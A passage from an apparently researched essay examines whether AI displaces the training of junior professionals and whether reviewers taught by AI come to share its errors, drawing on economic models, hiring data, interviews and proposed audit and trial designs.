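Her work during training, discounted to its start, is then worth T × X × e^(−rT) to the firm. This is largest when T = 1/r, or five years of training at a discount rate of 20%. The firm immediately teaches her enough to produce X/e, about 37% of her eventual output, and teaches her the rest gradually.

If AI alone can do work worth A per year, nobody will pay a junior to work below that level, so the firm has to bring her up to A at once. This makes no difference if X/e is already higher than A. If A is higher, the firm has less left to teach, and she leaves sooner. The table uses invented figures in thousands of dollars, with a discount rate of 20%.

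| AI's own work per year (A) | Trained person's work per year (X) | X divided by A | Length of training | Worth of the junior's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 | – | 5.0 years | 552 |
| 60 | 300 | 5.0 | 5.0 years | 552 |
| 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.0 years | 405 |
| 250 | 300 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | 228 |
| 200 | 600 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | 1,104 |

A firm that spends 300 to recruit a junior and bring her up to the starting level will stop hiring once the AI's own work is worth 250. If AI also doubles what a trained person can produce, as in the last row, training is more profitable than it was before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the two effects. Training is guaranteed to be as profitable as before if a trained person's work is worth more than *e* times the AI's own work, but it can also be as profitable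 at a lower ratio. If the AI's own work is worth 200 and a trained person's 500, the ratio is only 2.5, yet the junior's work is worth 916 to the firm.

For a future reviewer, X includes what clients will pay for her to catch the AI's errors. If clients can't tell which errors she caught, they may pay little more for her than for the AI, and the firm will have little reason to train her.

### Why a profession can lose when its firms gain

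Ide's model has many experts, some much better than others, and each takes on several novices. Novices do routine tasks and learn whatever their own expert knows. They would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess expertise if they default. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, and since wages can't fall below zero, the most they can pay is the full value of their work.

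When machines take over some routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The best experts let some go, and these novices move to weaker experts. Everyone still has a job, and output rises immediately because the machines are more productive than novices. But fewer people in the next generation have learned from the best experts, and that generation teaches the one after it.

Ide illustrates this with machines that are twice as productive as novices. Before the new automation, each active expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% per generation. Afterwards each trains 1.2, and growth falls to about 10%. By his formula, output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the automation, then 41% higher after one generation and 19% higher after two. By the third generation it is slightly lower, and the gap then widens. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts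 of when a real profession would fall behind.

The losses could therefore occur without any fall in junior employment. They may not occur if AI takes over tasks that taught novices nothing, such as formatting documents. There could even be gains if AI saved experts enough time that they took on more projects and trained more novices in total, or if it created new work for juniors. Ide thinks the evidence so far fits displacement better. He has no direct evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors, only press reports of graduates going to smaller firms and older research on recessions. That research found, for example, that economists who finished their studies when universities were hiring little started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

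*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) examines how much practice is left for everyone. In the model, workers learn faster when firms leave them more tasks, and the most skilled eventually become managers, who use the same technology to create new tasks. Skills are useful across the whole industry. Suppose a profession has 100 firms of equal size and experienced people move freely among them. A firm that keeps a bug fix for a junior bears the whole cost of the delay but can expect only about 1% of the benefit once she is experienced. Each firm therefore does better by giving the bug to AI, even if all 100 would be better off if they all kept training juniors.

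If people can learn a lot on the job, an economy like this can settle into one of two states. In one, firms automate little, workers learn quickly, and those who become managers keep creating new tasks. In the other, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate most or all of the beginners' work and little learning takes place. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the good state and slows it in the bad one. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so company accounts would not show that a profession had fallen into the trap. The loss falls almost entirely on workers, who earn less over their lives.

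Afrouzi and colleagues say a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. Garicano suggests that competing firms could share training costs, and mentions Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training. Rayo proposes that universities train students beyond the AI's level before firms hire them. This would move part of the cost from firms to universities, but earlier trials found that students can also lose unaided skill when they use AI.

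A rule that binds every firm would also work, because no firm would fall behind its rivals by obeying it. American nuclear plant operators have to train regularly in simulators for emergencies they never get to practise during automated operation. That rule maintains skills people already have, but a rule for beginners would have to specify what they should practise.

These economists measure skill as a single quantity. In their models, a senior like Ben, who shares the AI's blind spot, counts as equally skilled as one like Anna, who misses as many errors on average but different ones. A profession could therefore avoid the trap and still train reviewers who make the same mistakes as the AI.

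### What seniors, students and law-firm leaders report

The models assume that firms are taking routine work away from juniors. Two interview studies give some idea of how people in software and law see this. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), researchers at Seoul National University interviewed 14 people in March 2026 for about 50 minutes each. Seven were senior software engineers who assign work, and seven were students about to look for jobs. South Korean workers use AI heavily, and the country's large technology companies have stopped their open recruitment of junior developers.

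According to Help Net Security, a founder with more than twelve years' experience as a developer let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He could not think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription. In the same interview, he credited his own success to the menial work of his first job, such as debugging every day and testing whatever came back. Another senior developer said that generating code now took little effort but verifying it took a lot.

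The students seemed aware of what they were missing. One said he had seen only good examples and did not know what to avoid. Another had given up doing assignments alone because classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect marks. A senior engineer at a used-goods reseller said juniors could no longer learn from bad examples. Her team starts newcomers on a deliberately trivial change, such as adding a missing full stop, which they take through review and release. Later tasks come with less help, until the newcomer has to find a problem and solve it alone. But one senior at a large company with a formal training programme said junior work had barely changed.

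The other study, by the consultancy Positive Group and academic partners, drew on interviews with 16 senior leaders of large commercial law firms. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports that the interviews took place in September and October 2025 and covered six countries. Legal Cheek reports that the researchers worried less about juniors doing fewer routine tasks than about firms pushing them into advanced work too early. One leader said there was now less need to "interrogate sources". The researchers did not claim that any firm had solved the problem.

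Interviews like these are useful for showing how a decision looks to the person making it. The founder's account fits Afrouzi and colleagues' argument well, since he believed junior jobs had made him an expert but saw no harm to his own company in cutting them. The interviews also suggest what to measure, such as whether firms with formal training programmes keep more of the old work for juniors.

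These accounts can't show how common any of this is or whether juniors' skills have changed, because nobody tested the juniors. The founder had gone only a few months without his juniors, too little time for a shortage of seniors to appear. The seniors' memories are also a biased sample, because people who did years of menial work and became experts are there to recommend it, while those who did the same work and learned little have probably left. The Korean students had not yet started their careers, and the law study interviewed only leaders, so neither included juniors who had worked both with and without AI. Positive Group also had a commercial interest in its findings, because it advises firms on leadership and its report recommends particular leadership behaviours.

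### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In November 2025 they reported a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. Their August 2026 revision, with data to June, put the figure at 19% (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026).

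Employment among young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. This is roughly what we would expect if firms were giving beginners' tasks to AI and keeping the people who can check its work.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. According to Ide, they found that junior employment fell by 9% at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. This comparison links the fall more directly to AI, but early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways. For example, they may have hired too many people in 2021 and already been cutting back.

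Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the fall among young workers to interest rates. Rates began to rise in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the two explanations are hard to separate by timing. Higher rates could also affect beginners most, since a firm that wants to save money can stop recruiting.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises several other contrary findings. Lambert and Schindler found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those people can do from home, and that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported in 2025 that their results held without technology firms and without jobs that people can do remotely. If remote work is the cause of the fall in junior hiring, apprenticeship may still suffer,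 because the engineers in Emanuel's research received less feedback when they worked apart from their seniors.

Results from outside the United States are also mixed. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and employment among people aged 20 to 29, but it was not statistically significant after they controlled for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues found that online job advertisements across 110 economies fell in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

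Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to review code. The supply of future reviewers depends more on employment in the occupation than on the unemployment rate.

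Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers of 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Some read that the work was standardised, and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight more important, but only by 0.15 points. The case was hypothetical, but most of the people who receive this survey run their firms.

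The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, their hiring of experienced people. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise. If firms do what these managers expect, beginners will mostly get jobs that need judgement from the start. Westby and colleagues found signs of this in software, where junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release and the remaining junior posts required more experience. But juniors used to learn judgement by doing standardised tasks, such as fixing the delivery-date bug, and the managers would rather give those tasks to AI.

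On balance, young Americans have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause, but economists have not yet separated its effect from those of other causes. Fewer juniors would eventually mean fewer reviewers, but not necessarily worse ones. The remaining juniors might even learn more if each senior supervised fewer of them, a possibility Ide considers in an extension of his model.

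### When AI also corrects the trainee

AI might also take over part of the senior's role in training. A junior could fix the delivery-date bug herself and ask an AI model what is wrong with her fix. It would answer in seconds, whenever she asked. In the trial with 968 adults described earlier, people improved at empathic conversation when they did the talking and AI evaluated them. Ide cites research in which call-centre staff resolved 15% more problems with an AI assistant that suggested replies, so AI can evidently pass on some practical know-how.

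In Ide's model, the harm comes from a shortage of excellent mentors, because a novice learns only from the expert she works with. If AI gave every novice feedback as good as the best expert's, a graduate at a small firm could learn as much as one at a famous firm. Ide argues that working alone is a poor substitute for a mentor because much expertise is tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words. It is unclear how much of this expertise AI can teach, and the trials of AI tutors provide little evidence because they mostly tested knowledge that people can write down.

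For a future reviewer, the greater worry is where the corrections come from. In the worked example at the start, the AI was wrong on 2% of ordinary cases and 42% of blind-spot cases. Suppose the same AI marks a trainee's answers by comparing them with its own. It will wrongly correct about 2 of every 100 correct answers she gives on ordinary cases, and about 42 of every 100 on blind-spot cases. When she makes the same mistake as the AI, it will mark her answer as correct. This feedback quickly improves her answers on ordinary cases but trains her towards the AI's errors in the blind spot. It is stronger than the feedback that shifted people's judgements in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, where they saw the AI's answer but were not told that it was correct.

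A senior who learned the work before AI can tell a trainee when the trainee was right and the AI was wrong, but only if the senior examines the case herself. If she has the same AI draft her comments, the trainee gets the AI's correction under the senior's name.

Some corrections come from outside the workplace. If a developer's mistake gives customers abroad the wrong delivery dates, they will complain, and she may learn of it that way. Law has few outside checks of this kind, so lawyers would lose more than developers if AI replaced seniors in correcting juniors' work.

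AI could comment on trainees' routine work, and seniors could use the time this saves to correct trainees on the kinds of case where the AI is weak, if those are known. But firms have little reason to use the time this way. An hour a senior spends correcting a trainee's work produces nothing extra to bill that year, and if the trainee leaves, another firm benefits from the training.

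## How to test whether an AI-taught reviewer errs independently

Seniors can steer trainees towards the cases an AI gets wrong only if somebody has found those cases and checked whether the trainees get them wrong too. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but almost nobody has tried them on people trained with AI.

### The paired-error audit

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose that a hospital run a *paired-error audit* on its own cases before it adopts a language model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without AI. The hospital then gives the same information to the exact version of the model it intends to use, and marks both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case has one of four outcomes: both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. Accuracy alone would not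 show whether the model and the clinicians fail on the same cases, because two models can each be right 90% of the time while one fails where clinicians fail and the other catches what they miss.

The table shows their invented example of 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| All cases | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

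The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), but both are wrong on 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. The clinicians are wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong and about 9% of those it gets right.

Fifteen shared errors in 1,000 cases are enough to show that these errors are not independent, since the 95% confidence interval for the shared rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. But 1,000 cases are too few to confirm independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests rejecting a model if the shared rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, or about 0.86% here. To be confident that the rate is under that limit, the hospital needs the whole confidence interval to lie below it, which in 1,000 cases means two or fewer shared errors. A truly independent pair would produce about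 seven on average, and two or fewer in only 3% of audits. The same pair would pass 60% of the time with 20,000 cases and 90% of the time with around 40,000.

Few hospitals could establish the right answer in 40,000 cases, and no individual reviewer could work through that many for a test. Hospitals could pool their cases, but they would then learn only about clinicians on average.

The audit also leaves out two things that matter for a reviewer. First, it records what clinicians would conclude by themselves, but a reviewer also sees the AI's answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. Second, it doesn't separately count the cases where the clinician and the model give the same wrong diagnosis, which would make the audit more useful. When their wrong diagnoses differ, the disagreement gives somebody a reason to look again. For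 example, a patient might have a clot in the lung, but the clinician writes pneumonia and the model writes heart failure.

### Errors the AI made and errors somebody planted

Ghanem proposes measuring the coincident-failure ratio with a test set of three kinds of items: some with errors the AI made, some with errors someone planted without reference to the AI, and matching items with no errors. The ratio is the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of planted errors she misses.

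The planted errors measure how good the reviewer is at finding mistakes in general. If they copied the AI's typical mistakes, her detection rates for the planted errors and for the AI's own errors would both reflect the AI's blind spot, and their ratio would be near 1 however badly she did on the AI's errors.

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 reports with the AI's own errors and 50 with planted errors, mixed in with plenty of correct reports. She misses 20 of the AI's errors and 10 of the planted ones, so her ratio is 2. This test produced 30 misses from 100 faulty reports, whereas the audit found only 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases. The ratio is still imprecise for one person, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 3.8. Four times as many faulty reports would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.8.

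Ghanem would report the ratio separately for each type of error, since a reviewer can be independent of the AI on one type but not another. He would also keep the test set secret and replace it regularly.

A ratio above 1 could also mean that the planted errors were easier to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test that contained only false statements might therefore be too easy. But Litvak tested only AI reviewers, and he says it is unknown how his errors compare with those in real papers.

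Comparing AI-taught and pre-AI reviewers on the same reports removes much of this problem. An unusually easy set of planted errors will raise the ratio for both groups, so a difference between them will still be informative.

A test of reviewers should record what they finally decide as well as what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates videos of teaching. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%).

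### What doctors and models get wrong together

The best evidence on present-day doctors comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to these cases, each with one or more possible diagnoses. The researchers asked each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

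The models agreed on the first diagnosis more often with one another than with physicians. The difference was largest when both diagnoses were wrong. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they agreed less often than usual. Adding one physician's answers to a model's improved the results, although most of the models did better than the average physician.

The same data also show that doctors and models tend to fail on the same cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians left it off in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model had missed. By the audit's measure, they failed together about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as independence predicts, which is over the suggested limit of 1.2. This ratio cannot exceed about 2 here, because physicians missed about half of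 all cases. So physicians and models often found the same cases hard, as Eckhardt and Lee argued about programmers, but went wrong on them in different ways.

If a reviewer and the AI are both wrong about a case but reach different diagnoses, the disagreement gives her a reason to question the AI's. A reviewer who learned from the AI might lose this advantage. If she and the AI fail on the same cases as before but now give the same wrong answers, the audit's count of shared errors won't change, even though her review has become less useful.

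Nearly all of these physicians probably learned medicine before AI assistants existed, although Zöller and colleagues don't report when they trained or whether they used AI. They were 1,370 attending physicians, who are fully trained, 139 fellows in specialist training and 2,160 residents. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the newest models in the study date from early 2024. A resident in early 2024 would have started an American medical school in about 2019 or earlier. The platform was also in use by 2019, when *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues) reported on its users, nearly 80% of whom were trainees.

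Some residents may have used a chatbot late in their training, or had one open while they answered. The data are still close to an independent baseline, but they include no AI-taught group to compare it with. The cases are also an imperfect sample of practice, because an editorial board chose them partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded very common and very rare problems. The five models are now well out of date, and newer ones may overlap with doctors more or less.

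### A study with three groups of trainees

To find out whether AI teaching makes reviewers less independent, researchers could randomly assign new trainees to learn the same material in different ways. Suppose 900 radiology trainees are split evenly among three year-long courses. In the first, AI marks every scan and drafts every report. In the second, trainees use the same AI but regularly read scans alone and then learn what the patient had. In the third, trainees have no AI. All three groups see the same scans, and the same teachers spend the same amount of time with each group.

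Researchers could adapt a test that Trattner (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* for people who check claims online. Trattner would randomly assign people to four groups. In the first, an AI gives its verdict before people judge the claim. In the second, the AI shows them evidence and asks for their judgement before it gives its verdict. The third group checks claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time. One to two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The delay separates lasting learning from what people briefly remember, and the new claims stop them from repeating answers they have already seen. Trattner recommends longer follow-ups for tools that professionals use repeatedly, so trainees might take the test after two weeks, six months and a year.

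Trainee radiologists would review reports instead of claims. Some reports would contain real errors by the AI that taught the first two groups, some would contain planted errors, and most would be correct. Including reports by a second AI that tends to make different errors would also help. If AI-taught reviewers missed more of the first AI's errors than other reviewers did, but not more of the second AI's, they had probably absorbed the first AI's mistakes. Each reviewer could also record her own reading of a random half of the cases before seeing the reports, which would give researchers a paired-error audit from the same people.

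The next table uses invented figures to show how the results might look in one of the AI-taught groups.

| Group | Planted errors missed | AI's own errors missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI, for comparison | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| AI-taught, weaker all round | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| AI-taught, equally skilled but has absorbed the AI's mistakes | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| AI-taught, more skilled but has absorbed some mistakes | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |

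The ratio alone could mislead in both directions. The group that is weaker all round has the same ratio as the comparison group but misses 50% more errors. The last group has the worst ratio in the table but catches more of the AI's errors than people who trained without AI. Researchers should judge the courses by the share of the AI's errors that people miss, at similar false-alarm rates, and use the ratio to explain the result.

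The test needs about 300 trainees per course because reviewers probably vary widely. In the second of Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, the share of blind-spot samples that people misjudged while using the AI had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If trainees varied as much, researchers would need about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and would have to recruit 300 if a fifth dropped out. Trattner adds that more people can't make up for too few test items. Testing two hundred reviewers on the same five AI errors would show little about how people handle other errors.

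Trattner also points out that researchers cannot learn how people deal with an assistant's mistakes by studying one that is always right. The AI in these courses would have to make its real mistakes while it was teaching. If researchers knew about a mistake in advance, it would be hard to defend letting real trainees learn it for a year. Trattner says researchers should not postpone a necessary correction just to keep their data clean. They could instead identify the AI's errors after the course, which makes the test harder to plan, or use artificial diseases such as Lindsay syndrome, which makes it less like medicine.

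Such a study can easily be inconclusive, as his own example, an earlier collaborative study, was. In it, 552 American adults practised on ten health claims, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge sixteen new ones. People who had seen evidence and committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict did slightly worse than people who had seen the verdict first, but the difference could have been chance. The AI was always correct, and there was no group without practice, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone had learned anything.

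### The nearest existing experiment

No published study appears to have compared an AI-taught cohort with others on an AI's own errors, and the closest experiment measured something slightly different. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports finding no hospital that has published even the four-way table for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on the hospital's own cases.

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 576 medical trainees in China to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Everyone heard a one-hour lecture, then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases and judged 30 new scans. In the first of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned 336 trainees to have AI for only the workshop, only the judging, both or neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Surgery had confirmed every malignant nodule, and three years without significant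 change had confirmed every benign one.

In the second study, with 240 other trainees, one group had AI for only the first 15 scans. During the workshop, another group saw only the nodule's location and the AI's estimated probability of cancer, and they worked alone afterwards.

The researchers also calculated how well groups of three trainees would do by majority vote, and how well they would have done if their errors were independent. The table shows results for trainees working without AI. Figures for the second study cover the last 15 scans.

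| Study and earlier help | One trainee | Vote of three | Vote of three if independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| First: AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Second: none | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 points |
| Second: limited AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 points |
| Second: AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 points |

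All the trainees who had learned with AI did better alone than those who hadn't. Those who had watched a workshop with AI shared slightly fewer errors with one another, but their votes fell a little further short of independence than those of trainees who never had AI, so voting added slightly less to what each could do alone. For those who had diagnosed scans with the AI beside them, the shortfall was only about half as large as for trainees who never had AI. If they had all picked up the same mistakes from the AI, the shortfall should have been larger. This is indirect evidence that practice with AI need not make people err alike, even when the AI shows its answer first.

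He and colleagues compared the unaided trainees' errors with one another's and not with the AI's, so their result is not evidence about the coincident-failure ratio. They could get a first estimate of it from the scans they already have. In the first study, 84 trainees who had taken an AI workshop and 84 who hadn't each judged, without help, the five scans that the AI gets wrong. If the workshop group did worse on those five but better on the other 25, that would suggest they had learned the AI's mistakes. Five scans can't represent everything the AI gets wrong, and the workshop was far too short to stand in for years of training, but the comparison would take almost no extra work.

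### When nobody wants to work without AI

The course without AI would be the hardest to run. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on software developers. In early 2025 it had found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. It began the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and randomly decided for each of more than 800 tasks whether they could use AI.

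METR (2026) considered its new results unreliable because more developers were declining to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that barred AI, and another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals, and it says the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks. The developers who stayed away probably gained the most from AI, so their absence made AI look less useful than it was.

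These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so they had learned to program before AI. Their reluctance shows that a pre-AI cohort can become hard to observe without AI long before its members retire, but not that they can no longer do the work. This reluctance is a smaller problem for the test than for the training, since a pre-AI expert who reviews reports for the study needs to work unaided for only a few days. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, which would suit this test well. A trainee in the AI-free course would have to avoid AI for a year while her classmates used it, and in the programming trial described earlier, many participants in the pilot studies used AI despite instructions not to.

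Researchers could also collect judgements from pre-AI experts now and store them. For example, the physicians' answers in the Human Diagnosis Project data are on record, so researchers could run any new model on the same cases, and an AI-taught cohort could take them in ten years. But those answers are diagnoses, not reviews of AI reports, so researchers would have to collect new judgements to build a baseline for reviewers. They would also have to keep the cases out of models' training data. Partly for that reason, Zöller and colleagues share the full dataset only with researchers who want to check their results.

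### Who decides the right answer

Every test in this section needs someone to establish which answers are correct. If the reference answers come from experts who learned from the same AI, the study will tend to find that the AI and the reviewers it taught are right.

In the worked example at the start, Ben missed 62% of the AI's errors, mostly in its blind spot, while Anna missed 20% of errors on every kind of case. Suppose Ben wrote the reference answers and approved the AI's report whenever he saw nothing wrong. The AI's recorded error rate would be 2.3% instead of 6%. Anna would still catch 80% of the real errors, but Ben would have approved 62% of those she caught, and her correct objections to those would count as false alarms. Anyone who shared Ben's blind spot would score higher than Anna.

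*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the same problem for researchers who use human labels to evaluate an AI judge. If they treat imperfect labels as the truth, they measure only how often the judge agrees with the labeller. They can correct for this if they know how often the labeller errs, but the correction assumes that the labeller and the AI err independently given the true answer. When the labeller is an AI-taught expert, that independence is what the researchers are trying to test.

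A panel of experts trained before AI would be a better source for an independent baseline, if they record their answers before seeing the AI's and haven't already worked with that system for years.

### Learning from outcomes

A more hopeful argument is that people don't need an AI-free education if they can learn from real outcomes. A radiologist who learns from biopsies, a chemist whose reactions fail and a mathematician whose proof fails verification all get feedback that the AI had no part in. On this view, AI could teach them most of what they know, and this feedback would correct the errors.

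Outcomes can reveal the errors a reviewer shares with the AI only if they are known for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in medicine they often aren't. Suppose a hospital takes a biopsy only when the AI or the radiologist, Ben, sees something suspicious. When both call a scan clear, nobody takes a biopsy, so Ben gets plenty of feedback on the AI errors he already catches but none on the cancers they both miss. Screening programmes can partly make up for this by rechecking the earlier scans of people who later develop cancer, but that may take years. The benign nodules in He and colleagues' experiments needed three years of follow-up, by which time a trainee may have left the hospital.

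Experiments give faster answers, but someone has to choose which ones to run. If a chemist and her AI share a false assumption about a catalyst, and the AI suggests the experiments, they may never run the one that would show that the assumption is false.

Computer-checked proofs are the most independent check within their scope. A proof checker confirms every step mechanically, regardless of how plausible the argument looks. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Engineers have proved that its code meets its specification, but the proof depends on that specification and on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the code. If the specification omits a requirement, even a flawless proof will not reveal the omission. Ghanem cites a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents, in which shared failures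 clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a reviewer with different training makes shared errors less likely, but that without an outside standard the reviewer is still "checking code against code, not code against intent". An AI-taught reviewer who works from a clear specification could therefore catch errors she would otherwise share with the AI, and a reviewer with no AI training could miss errors if she had nothing to check against.

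Contact with outcomes is therefore a good reason to expect more independence from programmers, whose code crashes or passes its tests, than from radiologists, who see only some of the results. This reason is much weaker for historians, psychiatrists and lawyers, who have no biopsy or proof checker for most of their conclusions. Much of education also lacks such a check, and *EduPanel* had to test its results under five different rules for constructing the right answer. Some policies do have outcomes, but their effects may not be immediate, as in Zöller and colleagues' example of strategies against climate change.

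Planted errors can still test people in these fields, because whoever planted the error knows where it is. A law firm can change a date in a contract or invent a judgment, then count how many juniors notice. The AI's own mistakes are harder to use this way. If an AI relies on a real case that is only superficially similar, as in the limitation note described earlier, the only way to establish that it was wrong is to ask other lawyers.
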